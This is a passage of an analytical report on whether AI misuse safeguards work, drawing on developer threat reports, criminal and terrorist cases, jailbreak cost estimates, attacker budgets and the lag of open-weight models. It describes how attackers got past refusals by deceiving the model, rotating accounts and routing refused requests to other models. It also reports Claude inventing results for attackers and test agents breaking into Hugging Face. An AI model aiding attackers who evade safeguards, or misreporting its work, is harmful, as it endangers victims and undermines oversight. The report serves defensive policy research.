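The sums at stake can also be large compared with the measured cost of a jailbreak. Another criminal, a Russian speaker, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from a victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. A 2 percent chance of collecting $1.5 million is worth $30,000, about twice the $14,200 lower bound that the *AI Security Leaderboard* gives for breaking the strongest models. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid, so the real odds of payment are unknown.

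This criminal also wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. To get it, they attacked roughly 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed. Withholding the model stopped an attacker who had no trouble using the released ones.

The dating business needed far more output from the model than the extortionists did. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for these personas in conversations with at least 25,000 people. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the conversations showed neither the payments nor the deception.

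Refusals therefore cost the studio almost nothing. If safeguards had added one cent to each message, the studio would have paid about $23,600 more over the two weeks, or a little under a dollar per person. Anthropic doesn't report the studio's revenue, so it's unclear whether that would have mattered. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It says its general systems for catching fake accounts often disrupt businesses like this one, because these businesses buy access through networks of fake accounts.

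OpenAI has found less ambitious frauds. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts used for romance scams and fake legal services, both of which used long-standing tactics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to do its existing work more efficiently. Refusing the network's requests would remove any efficiency gain but would not stop the scams.

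### Armed groups

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools the group used for explosives, weapons repair and battlefield tactics. The tools sometimes refused, but the former members called the refusals manageable. Selected users were trained to get around them, could ask outside trainers for help, and moved to another account if they lost one.

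Most of the effort of evading safeguards seems to have been organizational. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train commanders, and 30 to 50 people attended one session. Both of the group's main factions set up specialist units to manage accounts and subscriptions, and ordinary fighters generally had to send their questions through commanders or these units. A lone attacker would have to learn the same things without that help. But the factions might have created the units anyway, to use AI well or to control who had access, so safeguards may account for only part of this effort.

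Former members said that AI had given them more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she doesn't claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and that one member could describe use in 2025. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, so people were recalling events from up to three years earlier. The study is good evidence that an organized group could treat early safeguards as a nuisance, but weak evidence about the classifiers developers have added since.

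Researchers cited by the German broadcaster DW found supporters of the Islamic State and right-wing extremists exchanging prompts and splitting the price of ChatGPT subscriptions. People who split a subscription may be sensitive to small costs, although they could also split the cost of a deposit or a purchased account.

The cell in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and two larger missile systems. Its members already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of software engineers to write guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

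Anthropic found the cell during an internal investigation into suspected weapons work, banned its accounts and shared information with government and industry partners. By then, the cell had built simulation software that works without Claude, and Anthropic could not take back what the cell had already obtained. The blocked requests presumably slowed the project, but Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much.

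### Whether AI replaced the attackers' skill

Some cases involve attackers with little skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reports that the same investigation covered a data thief who targeted at least 17 organizations and demanded six-figure ransoms from some of them. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) adds that Claude chose which data to steal and analyzed victims' finances to set the ransoms.

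In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the user's intent, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation.

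That result may partly reflect how accounts got into the sample. Suppose Anthropic investigates unskilled users only when they attempt something dangerous, but investigates members of known hacking groups even for minor work. The unskilled users in the sample would then look about as dangerous as the skilled ones, even if most unskilled users achieve nothing. Claude also graded users' skill from their prompts and tool use, which may be difficult when the model does much of the work.

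Criminals' own discussions provide contrary evidence. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that low-skilled people benefited little from AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts already met their needs. Skilled criminals used AI mostly for ordinary programming. The clearest disruption was in areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that safeguards were helping to keep new kinds of harm from growing.

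The two findings can both be true if a typical forum user gains little while a few attackers gain a lot. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out state hackers and serious organized crime, and successful criminals may not discuss their methods on forums. Their paper also appeared in March 2026, before some of the most serious cases in Anthropic's September report. Even those cases involved familiar methods. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes them as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which suggests AI mostly reduced the attackers' labor costs.

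### What attackers did after a refusal

None of the main cases shows a refusal ending an attempt. The most specific figure on refusals comes from the case of an Iranian attacker who used free accounts to build software for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the harmful purpose was less obvious, and the attacker ended up with working surveillance tools.

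If each openly malicious request had an independent 10 percent chance of being answered, ten requests would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Bans would probably have cost the attacker little, because the accounts were free.

Anthropic's clearest record of users switching to another model involves professional virologists. A platform that gave them covert access to Claude added a feature that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days. The researchers using the platform didn't need to find a jailbreak, so the main disadvantage for them was any difference in quality between the two models.

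Another biology researcher used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, which had less strict safeguards. Anthropic concludes that its classifiers forced this choice, and estimates that the models provided mostly clerical help. When Anthropic retired the first of these models, the researcher moved to another weak one. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but the researcher may just have preferred cheaper models. If Anthropic is right, its classifiers pushed the researcher to less useful models, though the work continued.

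Attackers may use several models for reasons other than refusals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of their work. The dating studio used Claude to handle conversations and other models to make images and suggest replies for paid human workers. Some users do switch models because of refusals, as the virologists' platform shows, but the reports of criminal cases don't trace a particular refused request from one model to the next.

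### The people missing from threat reports

Company reports include no cases in which a refusal worked, partly because of how companies choose cases. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, refusals make 900 give up, and the developer later catches 20 of the remaining 100. Its report will describe 20 people who got past the safeguards. If only 100 people had tried and refusals had stopped none of them, the report could look the same.

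Reported cases also omit undetected attackers. If a developer catches half of all careless attackers but only one in 20 careful ones, a report of 20 careless attackers and one careful one implies totals of about 40 and 20. Careful attackers would be about 5 percent of the reported attackers but a third of all attackers. Stolen API keys probably make this problem worse by hiding attackers among legitimate customers.

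Companies also publish only some of the cases they find. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major trends, and that AI companies generally don't release the data behind their reports. An AI developer has mixed incentives about publishing a dramatic case, because doing so promotes its investigators' work but also shows that its safeguards failed.

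Trends in reported cases are hard to interpret. In Guru and colleagues' sample, the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They suggest that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Deterring low-risk users could also raise the share. If a sample starts with 33 higher-risk and 67 low-risk accounts, and safeguards discourage 41 of the low-risk users, the higher-risk share rises to 56 percent with no increase in the number of higher-risk accounts.

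In its September report, Anthropic also says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have stopped attackers or led them to use other models. But Fable 5 had been available for less than three of the nine months covered, and attackers who used it successfully may have gone undetected.

### Data that would allow a better estimate

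Developers could publish how many users stop after one, three or ten refusals of clearly harmful requests, and how many later get an answer or return under another account. Reviewers would have to separate serious attempts from curiosity, since someone who asks one shocking question and leaves may never have planned anything. To measure how many users switch to a competitor, developers would have to compare records while protecting users' privacy. If 80 of 100 serious users stopped after a refusal but 30 of them soon made similar requests to a competitor, the refusals ended at most 50 attempts.

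Researchers could use the price of stolen accounts to estimate how much bans and identity checks add to an attacker's costs. If stolen accounts sold for $10 before a new identity check and $30 afterward, the check probably added about $20 to the cost of each replacement account. Researchers would also need sales figures, because prices can rise when more criminals want access. The advertised price may also understate the buyer's cost. Anthropic found one group that sold discounted "Claude" access but supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details.

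Monitoring the trade in jailbreaks may be practical. Hughes and colleagues describe research from 2023 which found that 212 services selling jailbroken AI relied on just eight underlying services, an average of more than 26 sellers for each. Cutting off one supplier could therefore affect many sellers at once. Comparing prices before and after such a disruption would show how easily the sellers replaced the supplier.

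Police and court records could reveal attackers whom developers missed, because an investigation often begins with the crime. As examples of lone attackers who turned to violence, the *AI Security Leaderboard* cites news reports of a special forces soldier who used AI to plan an explosion in Las Vegas and of a Florida lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT aided mass shooters. Complete chat logs from cases like these could show what the person asked, what the model refused and whether the person then tried something else.

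Comparing police records with developers' own could give a rough estimate of how many attackers escaped notice. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose a developer has identified 40 people who used its model for fraud, and police independently identify 20, five of whom are already on the developer's list. The developer found a quarter of the fraudsters in the police sample. If it also found a quarter of all the fraudsters using its model, there were about 160 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because careless fraudsters are more likely to be noticed by both the developer and the police.

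## State programs and other well-resourced attackers

Careful attackers are the hardest to count, and some of them work for governments. The argument that safeguards stop the wrong people is mainly about state attackers and other organized groups, which can cause a disaster and have the resources to find or buy a jailbreak.

People who support parts of this argument don't necessarily accept all of it. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on its interview with Adam Gleave, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models. A state could easily spare that much expert time. But Gleave doesn't conclude that safeguards are useless, and he now considers the problem "defense dominant with the right technologies". Cisco Talos's complaint about restrictions on defenders is closer to the critics' conclusion.

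The argument could fail for several reasons. A capable group might gain little from the model, or get caught using it. The model might also give novices the skill they lack, which would make stopping them much more important.

### A state-linked espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored them. They used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

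The attackers wrote software that ran many instances of Claude at once. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting through data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. If longer tasks got longer reviews, one operator could have supervised 24 to 30 of them at once.

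The estimate of 80 to 90 percent is hard to check. Anthropic says it analyzed the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain how it turned these into a share of the work. Anthropic could also see only what the attackers did with Claude, so the true share could be lower if they did other work elsewhere, such as building their software. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

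Claude's training to refuse harmful requests didn't stop the campaign, because the attackers deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic doesn't say how long the deception took, but nothing in its account suggests that it required much time or money. The case supports the critics' claim that capable groups can get past safeguards, at least those of 2025. Anthropic says it improved its cyber classifiers in response.

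Monitoring did better than refusal training. The attackers sent thousands of requests at peak times, several per second, and Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers went unnoticed. The attackers also seem to have passed their access to some victims' systems to other teams, and banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

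Outside critics objected that Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses or file signatures that investigators normally share. Without them, other security teams can't look for the same attackers or confirm what happened. Anthropic also published no evidence for its claim that China was responsible. The company had some interest in a dramatic account, since it recommends in its report that security teams use AI for defense. But it also admits there that its safeguards failed and that its model made things up.

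### What money and training did for Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, shows what a rich and determined group could do before AI was available. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues used interviews with former leaders, some on death row, to study how the cult developed its weapons.

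The cult spent millions of dollars on its weapons programs. Danzig and colleagues describe several well-educated leaders, including a physician, a chemist with a master's degree, and the head of the biological program, who had studied viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University. Danzig and colleagues estimate that in 1990 the cult produced 450 metric tons of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Members sprayed it from trucks near targets that included two US naval bases, an airport and Japan's parliament. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, not even a member who slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned.

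An attempt to use anthrax in 1993 also failed. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. He expects that even with one, it would have had trouble growing the bacteria and spreading them effectively. The head of the program had relevant degrees but lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, the skill people gain through practice rather than from instructions.

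Chemistry depended less on such skill. At the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig said that a trained chemist could follow a recipe, whereas "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which published the study, reported his remarks in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). But even the chemical program produced sarin only on a laboratory scale and never got its factory to work. One former leader thought it would have succeeded within a few more years.

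Aum's failures support the claim that mass harm takes capability, but they also show that a group can afford a jailbreak and still lack that capability. A modern Aum could easily spend $14,200, and it might be the kind of group that would gain most from expert advice, because Aum's members had equipment, some scientific training and the patience to keep trying. If they could have used a model to find out why their work was failing, its safeguards would have mattered a great deal.

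Making safeguards harder to evade probably wouldn't have stopped the cult on its own. Its leader ordered the botulinum program after the cult's election defeat in 1990, and the subway attack came about five years after that defeat. Four weeks spent on a jailbreak would have added less than 2 percent to that time. Fox News quotes the study's warning that "Terrorists need time" for trial and error, and Danzig compared the cult's repeated attempts to Russian roulette, in which many empty chambers don't make the next one safe.

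Fear of exposure affected Aum more. It didn't order its bacteria from the collections that supply researchers, and Bleek thinks this was because investigators could have traced the order. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig and colleagues conclude that even weak and intermittent police pressure greatly hindered the weapons programs.

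Secrecy also made it harder for the cult to get expert help. A small inner circle did most of the weapons work, which protected the secret but limited the skills available. An AI model could ease this problem for a similar group by giving it advice without the need to recruit another person. The developer of a hosted model can record the group's questions and report them, but a model running on the group's own computers avoids that risk.

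Records help only if someone acts on them. When neighbors complained about a foul smell during the anthrax attempt, the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A developer would repeat this failure if it flagged a dangerous conversation but didn't read it for two years. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, warns against generalizing too much from such a peculiar group. A more competent group might have made fewer mistakes and attracted less attention.

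### Attackers' budgets and the price of a jailbreak

In a 2024 report on preventing the theft of AI models, the research organization RAND defined five levels of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels. The last column of the table compares each budget with $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

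| Level | Typical attackers | Staff and time for one operation | Maximum budget | Budget divided by $14,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | 0.07 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | 0.7 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | 70 |
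| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | 700 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 leading specialists, several years | $1 billion | 70,000 |

RAND wrote these levels for model theft, so using them to judge who can afford a jailbreak is an inference, not a RAND finding. The comparison suggests that the strongest safeguards tested so far are expensive for OC1 and OC2 attackers to break but cheap for attackers above those levels. An OC1 attacker could still afford to jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

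The comparison looks similar in hours of work. Suppose a jailbreak takes one expert four weeks, or 160 hours. An OC3 group of ten people working for three months has about 4,800 hours, so the jailbreak would take about 3 percent of its time. It would take less than 0.1 percent of an OC4 group's 180,000 hours. If jailbreaks became 100 times harder to find, one would take 16,000 hours, which is more than three times what the OC3 group has but only 9 percent of the OC4 group's time. Very large improvements in safeguards could therefore put a jailbreak out of reach for criminals and terrorists but not for states.

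RAND acknowledges that putting attackers' money, skills and infrastructure on a single scale is a simplification. A group like Aum might have an OC3 budget but not the ten security professionals. The novice in the safety case described earlier has up to $30,000, three times the OC2 budget, but much less skill than an OC2 attacker. Such attackers might be unable to get a jailbreak unless somebody sells them one.

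The table may even overstate the burden on states. RAND points out that a state can develop an attack once and use it many times, so each use costs much less than the original work. Its example is a way of breaking into the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND also cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, and a remark by an FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

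### How much states gain from a model

The argument that states gain little from a model because they already employ experts is more convincing for biology than for espionage. A government with trained microbiologists and secure laboratories has the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked and can pay for years of experiments.

In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers relied overwhelmingly on widely available hacking tools, so Claude seems to have contributed labor more than new methods. Extra labor can still help attackers. Suppose a team can attack six organizations a month by hand and succeeds 20 percent of the time, for an average of 1.2 break-ins. With AI it attacks 30 a month, and although the model's mistakes lower the success rate to 15 percent, the average rises to 4.5 break-ins. An evaluator who measured only the success rate per attack would wrongly conclude that AI had made the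 team less effective.

A state may also be able to get a capable model without evading a hosted model's safeguards. It could train its own, download a publicly available one, or steal one. RAND's security levels were meant to address theft. Making jailbreaks harder doesn't prevent theft, so a developer worried about states also has to protect its own computers.

### Detection and the scale of state attacks

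RAND says that advanced attackers such as states usually remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A hosted AI model gives defenders another chance to notice an attack, because the attacker has to send requests through a company's servers. The detection of GTG-1002 shows that this can work against a well-resourced attacker.

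Monitors can also examine the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Gleave says that even when a model has been jailbroken, "it's really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing" it is about to do. But even a leading developer can miss a serious attack by its own systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Gleave points out that Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. The agents were part of an internal test with cyber safeguards removed, so the case is weak evidence about how well OpenAI monitors its customers.

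Detection matters more when an attacker uses the model often. If each target carries an independent 3 percent chance of exposing the operation, a state has a 97 percent chance of escaping notice after attacking one organization and a 40 percent chance after attacking 30. The Cognitive Revolution's notes compare jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. A state may save a valuable zero-day for important targets, since the vendor can fix the flaw once somebody notices it. The same reasoning would lead a state to use a good jailbreak sparingly. Safeguards would then reduce the number of attacks without stopping the most important ones.

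Reducing the number of operations could still prevent a lot of harm. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If AI did 80 percent of the work, the same staff could carry out 500 a year instead of 100, and at 90 percent, 1,000. If bans and blocked requests interrupted the work so often that AI did only 40 percent of it, they could carry out about 170. These figures assume that staff time is the only limit. In practice, a state also has to choose targets and use what it steals, so the increase would probably be smaller.

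The work of finding jailbreaks would contribute little to this reduction. Even if each of 100 operations needed a new jailbreak that took 160 hours to find, nine full-time experts could supply them all in a year. Interruptions hinder attackers more, because they can stop work on many targets at once. However, the people running a state campaign rarely risk arrest by the country whose companies they attack, so a ban may only delay them until they find new accounts or another model.

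### Novices and the groups in between

Novices greatly outnumber state programs, and defenders of safeguards often cite this as a reason to concentrate on novices. But a small group of attackers can account for much of the uplift that remains after safeguards. In the uplift model's worked example, the most patient 5 percent accounted for about half of it.

The critics' argument is weaker for AI agents that do the skilled work themselves, because it assumes that severe harm takes capability novices don't have, and an agent can provide it. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs through AISI's simulated company network cost a median of $168, so an OC1 attacker with $1,000 could pay for five. The same attacker couldn't afford a $14,200 search for a jailbreak. If Astra's safeguards cost at least that much to evade, they could be the main obstacle to a serious attack by an amateur, at least until somebody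 publishes a jailbreak.

Anthropic drew a similar lesson from GTG-1002, predicting that groups with less experience and money could now carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign doesn't show that, because professionals planned it and built the software that ran it. AISI's test is better evidence, despite its limitations, because its agents needed no human guidance.

The critics' assumption has held up better in biology. AI didn't clearly help the 153 novices in the 2025 laboratory trial complete the core tasks, and models have had less time to replace laboratory skills than computer skills. Safeguards that keep novices from getting biological advice may therefore have prevented little harm so far. That could change if models become much better at guiding people through practical work, or if novices can pay automated laboratories to do it for them.

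A skilled non-state group is the hardest case for both sides. Unlike most novices, it can afford a jailbreak, but it may lack a skill that a state could openly hire someone to provide. Suppose such a group has a 2 percent chance of carrying out a biological attack without AI and a 12 percent chance with an unprotected model. If it has $1 million and years to work, spending $50,000 and losing a month on a jailbreak would hardly lower the 12 percent chance.

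Monitoring could lower the group's chance of success much more. If there were a 50 percent chance that a developer would notice the project and the police would stop it in time, the group's chance of success would fall to 6 percent. A group that feared exposure as much as Aum did might avoid the hosted model and use a downloaded one. If the downloaded model gave the group a 5 percent chance, the safeguards would have removed 7 of the 10 percentage points of uplift, even though the group could easily afford the jailbreak. But if a later downloadable model raised the chance to 11 percent, the group could avoid the monitors and lose only one percentage point.

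## Whether safeguards buy enough time for society's defenses

Safeguards that attackers will eventually get around can still prevent harm if society becomes harder to attack in the meantime. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling which AI systems people build, and how those systems spread, gets harder as the number of developers grows and blocks good uses along with harmful ones. It therefore recommends adaptation as well, meaning steps that reduce the expected damage from an AI capability at a given level of spread.

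Society can adapt to a harmful use of AI by avoiding it, defending against it or remedying its effects. Against ransomware, for example, prosecutions can deter criminals, companies can fix vulnerable software, and victims with good backups can restore their data without paying. These measures help even against attackers who have a model without safeguards, but they take time to put in place.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, an interview with the former OpenAI board member, describes it as the period between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Toner thinks that using these periods well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute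 is also skeptical of copying nuclear nonproliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. A downloadable AI model has no such bottleneck, since anyone can copy it.

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) applies the argument to biology. Esvelt, a biologist, expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. He values delaying the development and misuse of such pathogens only because it gives people time to build systems that reliably detect threats and prevent nearly all infections.

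### When the delay ends

The useful delay from safeguards begins when a developer releases a protected model. It ends when a bypass becomes widely available or an equally capable unprotected model appears, whichever comes first. If the first takes B months and the second takes M months, the useful delay is

L = min(B, M)

If criminals start selling a jailbreak after ten months but an open-weight model matches the safeguarded model after four, the safeguards have delayed attackers by four months. Improving them so that the jailbreak takes 20 months would not lengthen the delay.

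A bypass may end the delay only until the developer repairs the safeguards, which would happen within a month under the safety case described earlier. But a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that people can keep sharing copies and run them where nobody can monitor them.

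Attackers who can find their own jailbreak don't have to wait for somebody else's jailbreak or model. AISI often broke GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, so safeguards might delay a well-resourced attacker by only days or weeks, even one without AISI's inside knowledge. The delay is therefore useful mostly against novices and criminals who would have to wait.

How much harm the delay prevents depends on what defenders finish before it ends. Let H be the harm an attack would do to an undefended society, and F(t) the share of that harm that defenses would prevent in month t. Postponing the attack from release until month L reduces its expected harm by

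H × [F(L) − F(0)]

If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, and defenses would prevent 20 percent of it at release but 50 percent four months later, delaying the attack by four months would prevent another $3 billion of damage. If defenses don't improve, the delay only postpones the damage. Ordinary crime is a partial exception, because a four-month delay spares victims four months of crime even if defenses stay the same.

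### How far open-weight models trail

The time until an equally capable model without safeguards appears is easier to measure than the time until a bypass spreads. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January. AISI's July estimate for cyber tasks was four to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made its own comparisons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for cyber.

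| Source and date | What the source compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | Overall capability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
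| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

In December 2026, according to Help Net Security, the NCSC gave a lag of four to six months, citing AISI's work. AISI thought the cyber gap had narrowed since its 2025 tests. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so Epoch's October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

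The choice of test can change the measured lag by months, even for a single model. On AISI's short cyber tasks, V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber. AISI gives the long simulations less weight because it has fewer of them, though they are closer to what an attacker has to do.

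These lags show how quickly open-weight models caught up with closed models in the past. When AISI cautioned against extrapolating, it had in mind the larger jumps made in April 2026 by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, in 50 of 410 attempts against part of the Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On this test, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in four to five months.

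Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about open-weight models, but the security company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 capable, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released about eight months before GLM-5.3. This suggests that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones than Anthropic's test indicates.

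The useful delay from a model's safeguards can also differ by task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws but trailed them at developing exploits. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, so its safeguards provided about 11 weeks of delay for finding known flaws. The delay for developing exploits had not ended when GLM-5.3 came out.

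Even the 11-week estimate may be too short, because GLM-5.3 seems to have learned some of the answers in training. When Irregular tested the model on flaws deliberately placed in public code, memorized code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorized code, but it is less useful to an attacker looking for flaws in a company's private software.

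### Early access and 423 repairs to Firefox

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a capable model before anyone else. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. One of the main reasons was the model's skill at developing exploits, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The model could find complex flaws and combine them into complete attacks. In June, Anthropic also limited Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

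Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had already worked with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6. In February 2026, that model found 22 flaws in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. According to Anthropic, that is about a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in the next version of Firefox. The pace increased much more after Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

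At the earlier pace of 30 a month, Mozilla would have fixed 120 of those 423 bugs (28 percent) during a four-month delay and 210 (50 percent) during a seven-month delay. At April's pace, fixing all 423 took one month. Giving Mozilla a better model therefore helped far more than three extra months of delay would have at the old pace.

Partway through the repairs, the share of bugs fixed can overstate the protection. An attacker may need only one or two flaws, so fixing 28 percent of them could leave plenty to choose from. Repairs prevent more attacks when so few flaws remain that attackers struggle to find any.

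Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes the company's earlier goal as making attacks on Firefox so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Mozilla now thinks defenders have a chance to win "decisively". But its 423 repairs don't show how many flaws are left, and a more capable model might find ones that Mythos Preview missed. A better test would be to have independent researchers search an old version of Firefox with a different model. If Mozilla had already fixed nearly everything they found, few flaws would probably remain.

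Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the faster pace to more capable models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering their reports. Attackers can improve their techniques too, though Mozilla had several months to practice with a model that attackers couldn't use.

Those months came from withholding Mythos Preview, not from making a public model harder to jailbreak. Withholding a model slows even skilled jailbreakers, unless they can steal the model or misuse a partner's access. It also prevents most defenders from using the model. The Firefox repairs are good evidence that time can be valuable, but weaker evidence that safeguards on widely available models like Fable 5 provide enough of it.

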